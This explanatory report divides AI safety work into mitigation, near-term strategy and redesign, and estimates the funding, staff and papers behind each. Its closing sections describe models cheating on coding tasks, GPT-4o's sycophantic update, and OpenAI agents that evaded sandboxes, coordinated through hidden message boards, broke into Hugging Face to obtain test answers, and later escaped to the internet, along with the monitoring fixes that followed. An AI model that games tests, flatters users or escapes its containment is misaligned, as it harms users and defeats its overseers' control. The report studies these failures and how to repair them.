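# Dividing effort in AI safety between short-term mitigation, near-term strategy and fundamental redesign

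## Three kinds of AI safety work and how to tell them apart

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence systems. Some engineers add filters to chatbots that people use today, some officials draft rules for models that companies may release in two or three years, and some theorists look for ways of building AI that would make most of the filters unnecessary. All this work draws on a limited supply of money, skilled people and political attention, so somebody has to decide how to divide these resources.

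Foundations and ministries face different versions of this decision. A foundation has to choose among proposals that could produce results next month, in three years or perhaps never. A ministry has few specialists, and other urgent work needs them too. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) consider whether African governments give AI safety little attention because they treat it as a luxury good, to be funded once hospitals and schools have what they need. They find some merit in that explanation but call it incomplete, since disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses have already reached the continent.

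The head of safety at a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, has a backlog of known faults and expects new ones. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge that established methods such as fine-tuning and monitoring could likely have prevented some recent incidents, which is a reason to assign the next engineer to existing safeguards. But they also report that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and people may struggle to verify this oversight, which is a reason to assign that engineer to other work. The choice is harder in one respect for a researcher choosing a project, because it commits several years of their career and one person cannot spread their effort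 across many projects.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes the tension between the AI safety and AI ethics research communities as an ongoing struggle over scarce attention, preparedness and funding. Part of that struggle is about who belongs in the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any research project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. This broad definition suits someone dividing effort between projects, because a narrow one would exclude whole groups of competing projects before anyone had compared them.

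### The three kinds and the sorting test

Short-term mitigation reduces harm from AI systems that are already deployed or about to be, without changing how such systems are built. Typical measures include filtering outputs, retraining a model to remove unwanted behavior, rolling back a faulty update, and isolating an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) more tightly from the networks around it.

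Near-term strategy, the middle category, consists of institutions, rules, evaluation, coordination and preparation meant to take effect within a few years, before much more capable systems arrive.

Fundamental redesign is research that would replace the way AI systems are built, so that safety comes from the design instead of being added afterwards. Its appeal rests on the old safety engineering principle that protection built into a product tends to last, whereas even well-made guards can fail, users can defeat them, and people may ignore instructions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes this principle from international standards.

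Two questions are enough to sort most projects: whether the work changes how systems are built, and when it must take effect to be useful.

Almost any technical work changes something about how AI systems are built, so this test needs a threshold. Developers build today's frontier models by a fairly standard recipe: they pretrain a large model on web-scale data, adjust its behaviour in further training, and then fit it into a product. A project that would replace a main part of this recipe is fundamental redesign, regardless of when it is needed. Better inputs or another round of the same training do not count. For all other projects, the category depends on timing. Work that must help during the life of present systems, or of those about to ship, is short-term mitigation, and work that must be in place within a few years is near-term strategy.

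Here is how six projects come out, all of them on the research agenda of Casper and colleagues.

| Project | Changes how systems are built? | When must it take effect? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared filters for pretraining data | No | Before the next training run | Short-term mitigation |
| Shared reporting of serious incidents | No | Within a few years | Near-term strategy |
| Assistance games | Yes | Before the systems that need it | Fundamental redesign |
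| World models with formal guarantees | Yes | Before the systems that need it | Fundamental redesign |
| Interpretability research | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Hard case |
| Independent model evaluation | No | Anything from weeks to years | Hard case |

Data filters remove child sexual abuse material, bioweapon protocols and similar content before a model can learn from it. They are harder to classify than the table suggests because their protection ends up inside the model. For models whose parameters anyone can download, Casper and colleagues call careful curation of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Filters still count as mitigation because they leave the training recipe unchanged. Durability therefore doesn't distinguish redesign from mitigation, and some mitigations will outlast the models engineers devised them for.

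Incident reporting gives regulators and developers a record to learn from, though it does little for the victim of the incident. The record has to exist before more serious incidents occur, with agreed formats and someone required to file reports.

Assistance games count as fundamental redesign because they replace the fixed target used in ordinary training. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Ordinary training rewards a measurable stand-in for that intent, and the stand-in can mislead. For example, a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In an assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about the user's goals and has to infer them and act on them under that uncertainty. The approach is far from finished, and Casper and colleagues point to open problems in defining a user's true goals when preferences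 are incomplete or shift under influence.

Work on world models with formal guarantees departs further from current practice. It aims to build systems whose developers can prove mathematically that they meet a written specification, given an explicit model of the world they act in.

### Two hard cases

Interpretability research tries to explain how a model turns inputs into outputs by examining the computations in between. Harding and Kirk-Giannini group it with model evaluation under research on understanding current systems, separate from research that prevents harm. Interpretability is difficult to classify because the sorting questions are about what somebody does with the knowledge it produces.

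The first year of experiments might be identical for all three kinds of work. Suppose a team finds an internal signal that appears when a model asserts something it represents as false. (Casper and colleagues note that existing techniques can sometimes suggest what a system internally "believes".) A developer could use the signal to trigger an alarm in next month's release, which would be short-term mitigation. An auditor could require a reading of the signal before approving models two years from now, which would be near-term strategy. Or a designer could use what the team learned to develop an architecture whose reasoning people can read from the start, which would be fundamental redesign.

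An allocator can sort projects by asking each applicant which decision or system would change first if the project succeeded. If the project has two such uses in different categories, the allocator can divide the cost between them. For example, a $900,000 grant might be counted as $600,000 for mitigation and $300,000 for redesign. An applicant who can't name any such use is proposing basic science, which may well deserve funding but should not be classified as redesign just because it sounds fundamental.

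Independent evaluation, in which people outside the company test its model, is hard to classify for a different reason. Testing doesn't change how anyone builds the system, so the classification depends only on when the work is meant to help, which varies with the task. An outside team that spends three weeks probing a finished model so that the developer can fix or delay it is doing short-term mitigation. The same team is doing near-term strategy when it writes testing standards or negotiates secure access to future models. Casper and colleagues describe the auditing field as still immature, and report that some models have begun to show awareness of being evaluated, which makes some of the results less trustworthy. Much of the useful work is therefore developing methods that will still work on later models. Near-term strategy is probably the better default category for evaluation as a field,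 with single pre-release tests counted as short-term mitigation.

Evaluation also reduces harm only indirectly. A test result needs an agreed threshold and somebody with the power to act when a model crosses it. An evaluation project that delivers excellent measurements in 2028 to an agency without that power will not have reduced harm by its target date.

### Where the test gives out

The answer about building can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the forerunner of the 2026 agenda, attributed the overlap between its development and control areas to disagreement over whether surrounding feedback loops and scaffolds are part of the system or act on it from outside. For example, a non-agentic AI model that checks every action of an agent before it is carried out is an added guard if the agent alone is the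 system, but a new design if the system includes both. Drawing the boundary around the model and its training puts the checker under mitigation, or under strategy if its builders intend it for agents a few years away. Another boundary would be defensible, but an allocator's totals will be meaningless if the boundary changes from one grant to the next.

Some work fits none of the three kinds because it doesn't change how systems are built and won't be useful for decades. An example is writing a constitution for a society with machines far beyond human ability. Some philosophical work isn't tied to any time frame. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, for example, count the question of when it is right to attribute agency to an AI system as safety research, and the answer might inform any of the three kinds or none. Such projects are best left out of the split unless somebody can say which decision they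 would inform.

Existing schemes for classifying safety research are not well suited to deciding how to divide effort. The 2026 agenda, for example, sorts research by stage: assessing risks, developing the system, controlling it after deployment, and making society resilient to what goes wrong. These stages follow the life of a product, which is useful to engineers, but the development stage includes both data filters and systems with formal guarantees, which differ enormously in cost, when they could be ready, and chance of success. The agenda also excludes AI policy research, so it omits a large part of the middle category.

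### How the division arose

Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, found that much commentary on AI's effects fell into two clusters. The larger one dealt with how applications already in use or close to it bear on existing law and politics, such as liability for self-driving cars, bias in algorithms, privacy and the explanation of automated decisions. The other dealt with existential risk from extreme advances such as superintelligence. They saw "a wide gap receiving less attention" between the two clusters.

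They also offered a criterion for what belongs in the middle range. In the near term, AI contributes to or takes over decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make, as when it advises a doctor or replaces a driver. In the middle range, AI is applied on a larger scale, and its scope, complexity and integration change as well. It might do what present actors do, but on a scale that strips those actors of power. It might take over outcomes that no single actor now decides, such as those of a market. Or it might do things that nobody does at present. The middle range extends only as far as human control does. Within it, AI is not self-directed, and people still develop and deploy it to a substantial degree.

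This criterion classifies impacts rather than work, so it indicates what near-term strategy should prepare for but doesn't determine which projects belong there. It has also become harder to tell where the category it defines ends, because companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight, although people still build them, switch them on and set their goals. Parson and colleagues foresaw some of this and conceded that the practical extent of human control might be ambiguous in particular applications.

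By 2018, technical researchers had their own three-way scheme. Short-term work covered practical risks in deploying machine learning, such as poisoned training data, leaks of training data, undesirable bias and models that nobody can interpret. Mid-term work dealt with future systems that would be more powerful and more widely deployed. It covered how to specify and supervise their rewards, prevent side effects, make them generalise safely to unfamiliar situations and keep them under control. Long-term work was theoretical and dealt with superintelligence, especially how such a system could stay aligned while improving itself.

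Much of that middle class meets the test for near-term strategy, although it contains no institutions or rules and so isn't what most policy people would picture. Better supervision of reward-based training, for example, keeps the existing training method and has to be ready within a few years, which makes it technical preparation. A careful allocator will count technical preparation separately within near-term strategy, because whether the category is neglected may depend on whether this work is included.

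Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, went on to ask what "near", "medium" and "long" measure, and found six candidates:

- chronology, the plain count of years;
- feasibility, or how ambitious the AI is;
- certainty about whether anyone can build it;
- capability;
- the size of its impacts on the society of its time;
- urgency.

Near-term AI comes soonest and is the least ambitious and least capable, with arguably the mildest impacts, but it is also the most certain and arguably the most urgent. Long-term AI is the opposite on all six counts, and medium-term AI falls in between. Baum doubted that any one choice of dimension was correct for all purposes. He combined feasibility and capability to test the hypothesis that some intermediate period matters to both camps. He defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being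 built and deployed without a major breakthrough. He defined long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is whatever lies between the two.

Baum himself described the odd results of mixing dimensions. The US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber through the 2050s. If it fitted the aircraft with 2020 algorithms and never updated them, they would remain "near-term AI" for more than thirty years. Conversely, some of the surveys he collected included early dates for human-level AI, so "long-term" AI could arrive soon and the medium term could be very short. He also warned that the meaning of all three terms shifts with the date of writing. A 2020 plan for the medium term may now be a plan for the present, so an allocator who takes over an old list of priorities should re-sort every item.

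### The objection to the labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made the case that the usual labels do harm. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate matters: whether research deals with current or much more advanced capabilities, whether it looks at immediate or distant impacts, how certain those impacts are, and how extreme. All four are matters of degree. Capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity are better understood, in their view, as reasons people have for choosing a subject. (Baum also lists "impacts", but he means their size, which Prunkl and Whittlestone call extremity; for them the word refers to when the effects fall.)

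It is easy to find published work that confuses how soon an issue will arise with how advanced the AI must be. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a career guide by Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or far more, with much more advanced AI. This kind of confusion also leads to bad arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by using a survey of experts to suggest that it was not close. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable it is to work on such risks today.

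The worst mistake in allocating effort is to assume that today's systems have only short-term effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate might have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality, and how data-hungry applications may alter privacy norms over the long run. Such research concerns near-term capabilities but long-term impacts, so people who sort work into only two categories tend to overlook it.

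In a hypothetical case, a welfare office uses a scoring model that wrongly turns down applicants from one district. A funder who treats this as a present harm, because the system is already in use, pays only to correct the model. The correction is worthwhile short-term mitigation. But if the office has meanwhile dismissed the staff who heard appeals, the lasting damage is the loss of the appeals procedure. The funder has overlooked the near-term strategy, which is to restore that procedure and set rules for future models.

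The two-question test avoids this error because it assigns a date to the work, not to the technology or the harm, but it does not answer the whole objection. Two projects in the same category can differ widely in how certain their benefit is and how extreme the harm they would prevent is, so the allocator has to estimate both separately when comparing them. A repair needed this month counts as mitigation even if it prevents damage lasting forty years, and its value should include all forty years.

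### What "near-term" means elsewhere

In much of this literature, "near-term" means the present. Prunkl and Whittlestone found authors applying it to problems that society already faces or will face very soon, and Iluobe and Selvan still use it in 2026 for risks from existing systems, such as electoral disinformation. This report uses "near-term strategy" for the middle category. Other authors who call for more "near-term" work usually want something closer to short-term mitigation, sometimes together with rules to address present harms.

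"Mid-term" is the closer match, with a longer window. Prunkl and Whittlestone put it at five to ten years. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an undated essay from the University of Cambridge, extends this to fifteen and looks for a "sweet spot" in that period, when impacts are near enough to foresee but not yet entrenched. Near-term strategy has no fixed number of years. Its deadline is the arrival of much more capable systems, so people who expect those systems in three years will put fewer projects in this category than people who expect them in fifteen.

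### Two terms for comparing the kinds

Classifying a project does not determine its value. Marginal return is the good done by the next unit of money or labour, not the average good done per unit spent so far. Neglectedness is how little effort a kind of work receives relative to how much it could put to good use.

Neglect is an unreliable sign that more work in a field will have a high marginal return. People often infer one from the other because the best opportunities in an empty field are still open, but a field may be empty for a good reason, such as that nobody knows how to make progress in it or there is nobody to hire. *ai safety landscape and strategic gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several activities as underfunded, including live demonstrations of AI capabilities for decision-makers. It suggests that these may have a higher marginal impact than more prestigious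 research if timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of capability) are short. A count of grants could confirm that such demonstrations receive little money, but the benefit of another one also depends on the timelines and on what the decision-makers who see it do afterwards.

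## Counting where money, people and papers go now

To judge whether a kind of work gets too little effort, an allocator needs to know how much effort others already put into it. Public figures are usually sorted by funder, employer or research topic, so the allocator has to collect them and re-sort them by design and timing. Money, staff and papers are the obvious things to count, but they lead to different estimates of how much effort goes into near-term strategy.

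### Grants and company budgets

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders based on public information, is a useful starting point for grants, though it states that its numbers are often best guesses. One example is its 2026 estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. A Longview staff member reported that the organization directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. For 2026, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses a total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. It doubles that $177 million increase to estimate $354 million for the full year, nearly six times the 2025 figure. This assumes that the second half of the year will look like the first.

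Other entries are based on plans. Macroscopic Ventures wrote in a job posting that it would donate $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced $20–40 million. Adding these to Longview's estimate gives a total of $474–494 million for 2026, or $297–317 million counting only the increase Longview had shown by June. The choice between the two Longview figures changes the total by $177 million, which is more than the other two funders together plan to give.

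The uncertainty about Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, may be even larger. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts the foundation's public grants from two funds, and its compiler does not know the total of the non-public AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving reportedly gave around $1 billion in total in 2025, so the non-public grants could be trivial or could exceed everything Longview directed that year. Omitting them lowers the Bulletin's total, but double counting may inflate it, because the same dollars may appear in two rows when Coefficient Giving funds an organisation that passes the money on.

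A digest of funders also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a large sum. A hypothetical developer with 150 safety staff who cost $800,000 each, including computing, would spend $120 million a year, more than Macroscopic plans to give. Companies probably spend most of their safety money on their own current and upcoming models, so leaving it out makes mitigation and evaluation look less well funded than they are.

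Company spending on policy belongs in a separate column, as opposition that near-term strategy work has to overcome. Michael Dickens, who wrote the Effective Altruism Forum post on strategic gaps, judges that companies mostly use this money to oppose safety regulation. Adding it to the total for near-term strategy would count lobbying against regulation as effort towards it.

None of these totals shows how the money divides among the three kinds of work. To find out, an allocator has to read the descriptions in funders' published grant lists and ask what each grantee would change and by when. Grants for general support also have to be split according to what the grantee's staff work on. If an institute has five people on model evaluation, three on drafting rules and two on theory, $1.6 million of a $2 million grant might count as near-term strategy. The other $400,000 would stay unsorted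 until someone asks what the theory is for.

### The estimate of under a tenth

People who argue that implementation is neglected are most likely to quote a figure from the summary of Dickens's post. It reports "quick estimates" that funding for implementation is less than 10% of funding for all safety research. Implementation means getting governments and companies to adopt what researchers recommend, for example by drafting legislation and briefing officials.

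This is a very rough number. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned the post and prepared its summary. Dickens wrote the body in three months, without a background in policy. He says there that he made no serious attempt to estimate the volumes of research and advocacy, and that his "sense" is that research gets much more. The post covers 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations, but it gives no grant total from which a reader could recalculate the percentage.

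Even if the estimate is right, it covers only part of the middle category. The comparison counts policy research, evaluation and technical preparation as research, though much of each is near-term strategy. Suppose, for illustration, that research receives $200 million, including $30 million for policy research and $40 million for evaluation, and that implementation receives $18 million. Implementation is then 9% of research, consistent with the estimate, but adding policy research and evaluation brings the middle category to $88 million of the $218 million total, or 40%.

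### Full-time staff

Counting staff avoids some of the problems of counting grants, because each person is counted once however many funders pay their salary. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists organisations and adds up their full-time equivalents. It counts 489 at 45 organisations that do non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or roughly 500, compared with about 600 in technical research. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 100 in non-technical work and 300 in technical research, so the non-technical share of the field rose from a quarter in 2022 to about 45% in 2025.

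Near-term strategy hardly looks neglected. It would include nearly all the non-technical work, and some technical staff do evaluation or technical preparation, which would raise its share further.

But the count depends on which organisations are listed. The non-technical ones average eleven people each, so the list can hardly include the moderation departments of large platforms or most of the officials who enforce existing law on automated decisions. Many of those people do short-term mitigation, and some do near-term strategy, without calling it AI safety. A headcount also gives a new graduate the same weight as the head of a government institute.

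Advocates are a minority of the non-technical group. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's estimate, based on LinkedIn data, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Applying that ratio to all 489 non-technical staff would give about 122 advocates, or 11% of the 1,100 people in the field. This figure is rough because some non-technical staff are neither researchers nor advocates.

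### Published papers

Papers are easier to count than money, and researchers have counted them more carefully. For their systematic review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) fixed their search terms and exclusion rules in advance so that others could repeat the search. They found 2,783 candidates by searching two large indexes of academic literature and following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of them.

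Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the 383 papers by the risk each one addresses. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as models that fail on corrupted images or wrongly labelled data. The next largest groups cover lack of monitoring, misspecified systems and lack of control enforcement, followed by unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing data. The smallest group, undesirable behaviour, contains the theoretical papers on agents that modify themselves and the few that discuss existential risk directly. They conclude that safety research is much broader than its association with existential risk suggests.

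The review's search method matters as much to an allocator as its result. One of the three safety terms in the query was "robust", so the search was bound to return many papers on robustness. The review left out papers tied to one narrow application, which would include many repairs to deployed systems, and most preprints and forum posts, where much work on advanced AI first appears. It also closed on 1 November 2023, so it misses the years when companies began to sell agents widely.

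Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined how much research covers AI systems after deployment. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, and a model to assign each one to one of eight topics. Company papers increasingly concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Throughout the period, the companies gave low priority to policy and governance and to risks after deployment.

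Their best-known result is that only 4% of company papers and 6% of academic papers deal with high-risk areas of deployment, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These are percentages of all the generative AI papers, including the many unrelated to safety. Strauss and colleagues also report what share of the papers in each area count as safety research, from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. Multiplying each area's papers by that share gives roughly 114 safety papers on high-risk deployment out of 693 safety papers, with each institution credited only for its share of a paper's authors. That is about one in six, which is still modest for the problems that users meet first, but several times the 4% and 6% above.

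Papers also poorly reflect what companies do. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that firms increasingly keep findings internal. Their database has only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies run such systems every day. Companies often mitigate a problem by changing the product, which leaves nothing to publish.

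The third and largest count comes from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 study of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers come from the earlier review's collection, with additions from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, this time including preprints. The study's main result is that 95.4% of the papers don't engage substantively with the other field. The supplementary tables, which count how often each of 70 safety strategies occurs, are more useful for a baseline.

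### Sorting one dataset again

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh gave each paper up to three method labels, and the safety strategies received 3,813 labels in all. The table below regroups those labels by the two sorting questions. Evaluation counts as near-term strategy by default, and interpretability, the other hard case, is listed separately.

| Class | Strategies and their labels | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
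| Short-term mitigation | Robustness (944), deployment engineering (265), constraints and unlearning (201), training from feedback (87), detecting attacks and misbehaviour (68) | 1,565 | 41% |
| Near-term strategy: evaluation | Science of evaluations (203), benchmarks and test environments (177), risk assessments and audits (150), other testing and standards (161) | 691 | 18% |
| Near-term strategy: technical preparation | Specifying and learning rewards (198), scalable oversight (29) | 227 | 6% |
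| Near-term strategy: rules and forecasts | Forecasting (43), capability thresholds (39), safety cases (25) | 107 | 3% |
| Fundamental redesign | Learning preferences under uncertainty (64), error bounds and formal verification (44), theory of corrigibility (32) | 140 | 4% |
| Interpretability | All ten strategies | 526 | 14% |
| Unsorted | Mathematical and decision theory, normative work, surveys, study of the field itself | 557 | 15% |

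Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise systems whose work is too extensive or too difficult to check directly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The redesign row overcounts redesign work, since much formal verification checks ordinary neural networks without changing how they are trained.

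On this coding, near-term strategy has 1,025 labels, or 27% of the total. That is two thirds as many as mitigation and seven times as many as redesign. However, two thirds of the near-term strategy labels are for evaluation, so the count depends heavily on the default of putting evaluation in that category. The next table shows how the count changes when the doubtful groups move to other categories.

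| Change to the coding | Middle category | Share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,025 | 27% |
| Interpretability joins it | 1,551 | 41% |
| Interpretability and generalisation to unfamiliar inputs (217) join it | 1,768 | 46% |
| Technical preparation moves to mitigation | 798 | 21% |
| Evaluation moves to mitigation | 334 | 9% |
| Evaluation and technical preparation both move to mitigation | 107 | 3% |

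So the same labels can produce a middle category of 3% or 46%. Most of the drop to the low figure comes from how evaluation work is classified. The category is nearly empty if benchmarks are treated as routine checks on the next release, but large if they are treated as groundwork for future regulation. Each description could be right for some papers, and finding the proportions would require reading them.

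Redesign's share is harder to change by reclassifying labels. Counting the 316 labels for mathematical foundations, decision theory and related theory as redesign would raise its share from 4% to 12%, and adding all of interpretability would raise it to 26%. Adding all of interpretability is hard to defend, because most interpretability papers examine models that developers built in the ordinary way.

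The mitigation row looks large mainly because of robustness, which accounts for a quarter of all labels and which the original search terms favoured. Little of the row concerns repairs for people harmed by a deployed system. Monitoring after deployment, which is part of this largest class, has 50 labels, just over 1%. Strauss and colleagues also found that deployment had low priority. Removing the robustness group would raise near-term strategy's share from 27% to 36%.

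One author assigned the underlying labels from titles and abstracts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody compared that round of annotation with an independent judgement. The labels also ignore cost, so a paper on a simulated robot counts as much as a two-year programme to test frontier models.

The choice of literature affects the rules row most. Of the ethics papers' 755 labels for governance, accountability and compliance, 272 are for audits and impact assessments, which belong with evaluation. The other 483 cover legal rules, documentation standards, liability, incident reporting and similar work, more than four times the 107 labels in the safety literature. That work counts towards the baseline under the broad definition of AI safety, which includes ethics research, though part of it deals only with present systems. A funder who reads only the safety literature will therefore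 underestimate how much work on rules exists.

Research agendas can't supply the missing counts. The 2026 Singapore Consensus ranks what experts consider urgent but does not count the people working on it. It also leaves out policy research, so its omission of institutions is not evidence of how many people work on them.

### Do the counts show a neglected middle?

Non-technical work employs close to half the people in the staff count, and near-term strategy has about a quarter of the labels in the safety literature under the default coding, so these counts do not show that near-term strategy as a whole is small. Of the three kinds of work, only fundamental redesign looks small under most codings of the papers.

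The counts better support a narrower claim, that few people work on getting rules and institutions adopted. Rules and forecasts have 3% of the safety labels, advocates might be 11% of staff, and implementation may receive less than a tenth of the funding that research does. The last two figures aren't fully independent, because the funding estimate and the ratio behind the staff figure both come from Dickens's post. Counting papers is also a poor way to measure this work, since an official who spends a year negotiating a reporting rule may publish nothing. I think a shortage is likely, but its size will remain unknown until somebody sorts a full list of grants.

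## What short-term mitigation buys and where it stops

Short-term mitigation has the largest share of the safety papers counted above, but most of the practical work never appears in a paper. Companies repair their systems in a cycle in which somebody notices a fault and engineers reproduce it, fix it, test the fix, release it and watch what happens. The value of more funding depends on which step is slowing down the others, and that step isn't always the fix.

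### The repair cycle

A user's complaint, a monitoring alert or a test during training can reveal a fault. Engineers then look for conditions that reproduce it reliably, so they can later tell whether they have removed it. They also look for the cause, and Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay on catching and correcting misaligned models, suggests doing this by reading training logs, testing versions saved at different points in training, and running small experiments to check the explanation. The fix should then address the cause and not just the first symptoms. For example, when Anthropic found partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheating on coding tasks, it adjusted the later training, which partly solved the problem.

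The available fixes differ in speed and in how much of the fault they leave behind. A filter blocks bad outputs but doesn't make the model less likely to produce them. A rollback quickly restores an earlier version but loses whatever the newer one did better. Rolling back requires the developer to control every copy, and a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that nobody can roll back an open-source model. Tighter isolation limits what a system can reach, whatever its objective. Retraining changes the model itself, but it is slow and expensive.

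Vendors typically release major updates only once or twice a year, so known faults can persist for months. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tried to shorten that wait with a small patch, a learned prefix that goes in front of every input and leaves the model unchanged. They first train the prefix to make the patched model imitate a safer model's answers, then train it on pairs of answers to make the patched model prefer the safer model's answer to the original's. On Llama-3 8B, a small open model, the patch cut toxic language substantially, while a written instruction to generate safe responses made little difference. A similar patch reduced gender bias almost to the level of a specially trained model. But the method works only if someone has already built a safer model to imitate.

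One way to test a fix is to replay the original failure. After one of its models pursued misaligned actions in internal use, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of the same environments with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low in severity. A replay is good evidence of whether a fix works on the known fault, but it reveals little about new faults, so the developer has to keep monitoring the model after release.

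### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released and withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, staff watching early use could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

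Users were therefore exposed to the fault for about five days. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so waiting for the next one might have taken ten weeks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so sparing them those extra weeks was valuable even if the fault seriously harmed only a tiny fraction of them.

The problem came from how OpenAI had trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to score higher. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

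OpenAI's checks before the release had failed to stop the sycophantic update. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Yet Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had an entire section on avoiding it.

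OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but nobody had made that work part of the release process. A few weeks of engineering to turn existing research into a release test might have prevented this incident, while another research grant on flattery probably would not have. OpenAI later said it was adding such a test and would let behavioural faults block a launch even when user trials went well.

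### The break-in at Hugging Face and the September escape

OpenAI's second case began inside the company, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents in training runs from May 2026 found ways around the restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and left messages where other agents could read them. An internal team saw some of this in late May. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the responders did not understand what the agents had been doing. They closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

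Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find the answers to a difficult cybersecurity test so they could cheat on it. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An OpenAI security alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, and the next day staff connected the activity to the break-in.

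OpenAI's fixes included isolating its sandboxes (closed environments in which agents run) more strictly and restricting their network access. It required automated monitors to read the reasoning that its more capable models write down before acting, whenever they are trained or evaluated with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

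OpenAI ran this evaluation without the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software, which later tests found could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also reports that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company improved its monitoring using lessons from the same incident.

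On 20 September another agent escaped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its new controls on 18 August. The agent was supposed to search for information using only stored web pages, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that one of its questions was about the capital of France. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not then stop automatically as it should have, and it took more than two hours for someone to stop it by hand.

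The September figures still suggest that the fixes helped. The first human response took three minutes in September, whereas in July the agents had been back online for eleven days before an alert led to an investigation. The two cases aren't directly comparable, since the September agent was doing a web search and the July agents were practising break-ins. Kahn also cautions that OpenAI's account may not cover the full extent of the latest lapses.

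*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), a press report, quotes the safety case behind the September run. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. The reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, yet the agent still escaped. The most useful next repair would therefore probably have been a stop mechanism that worked, rather than a better detector.

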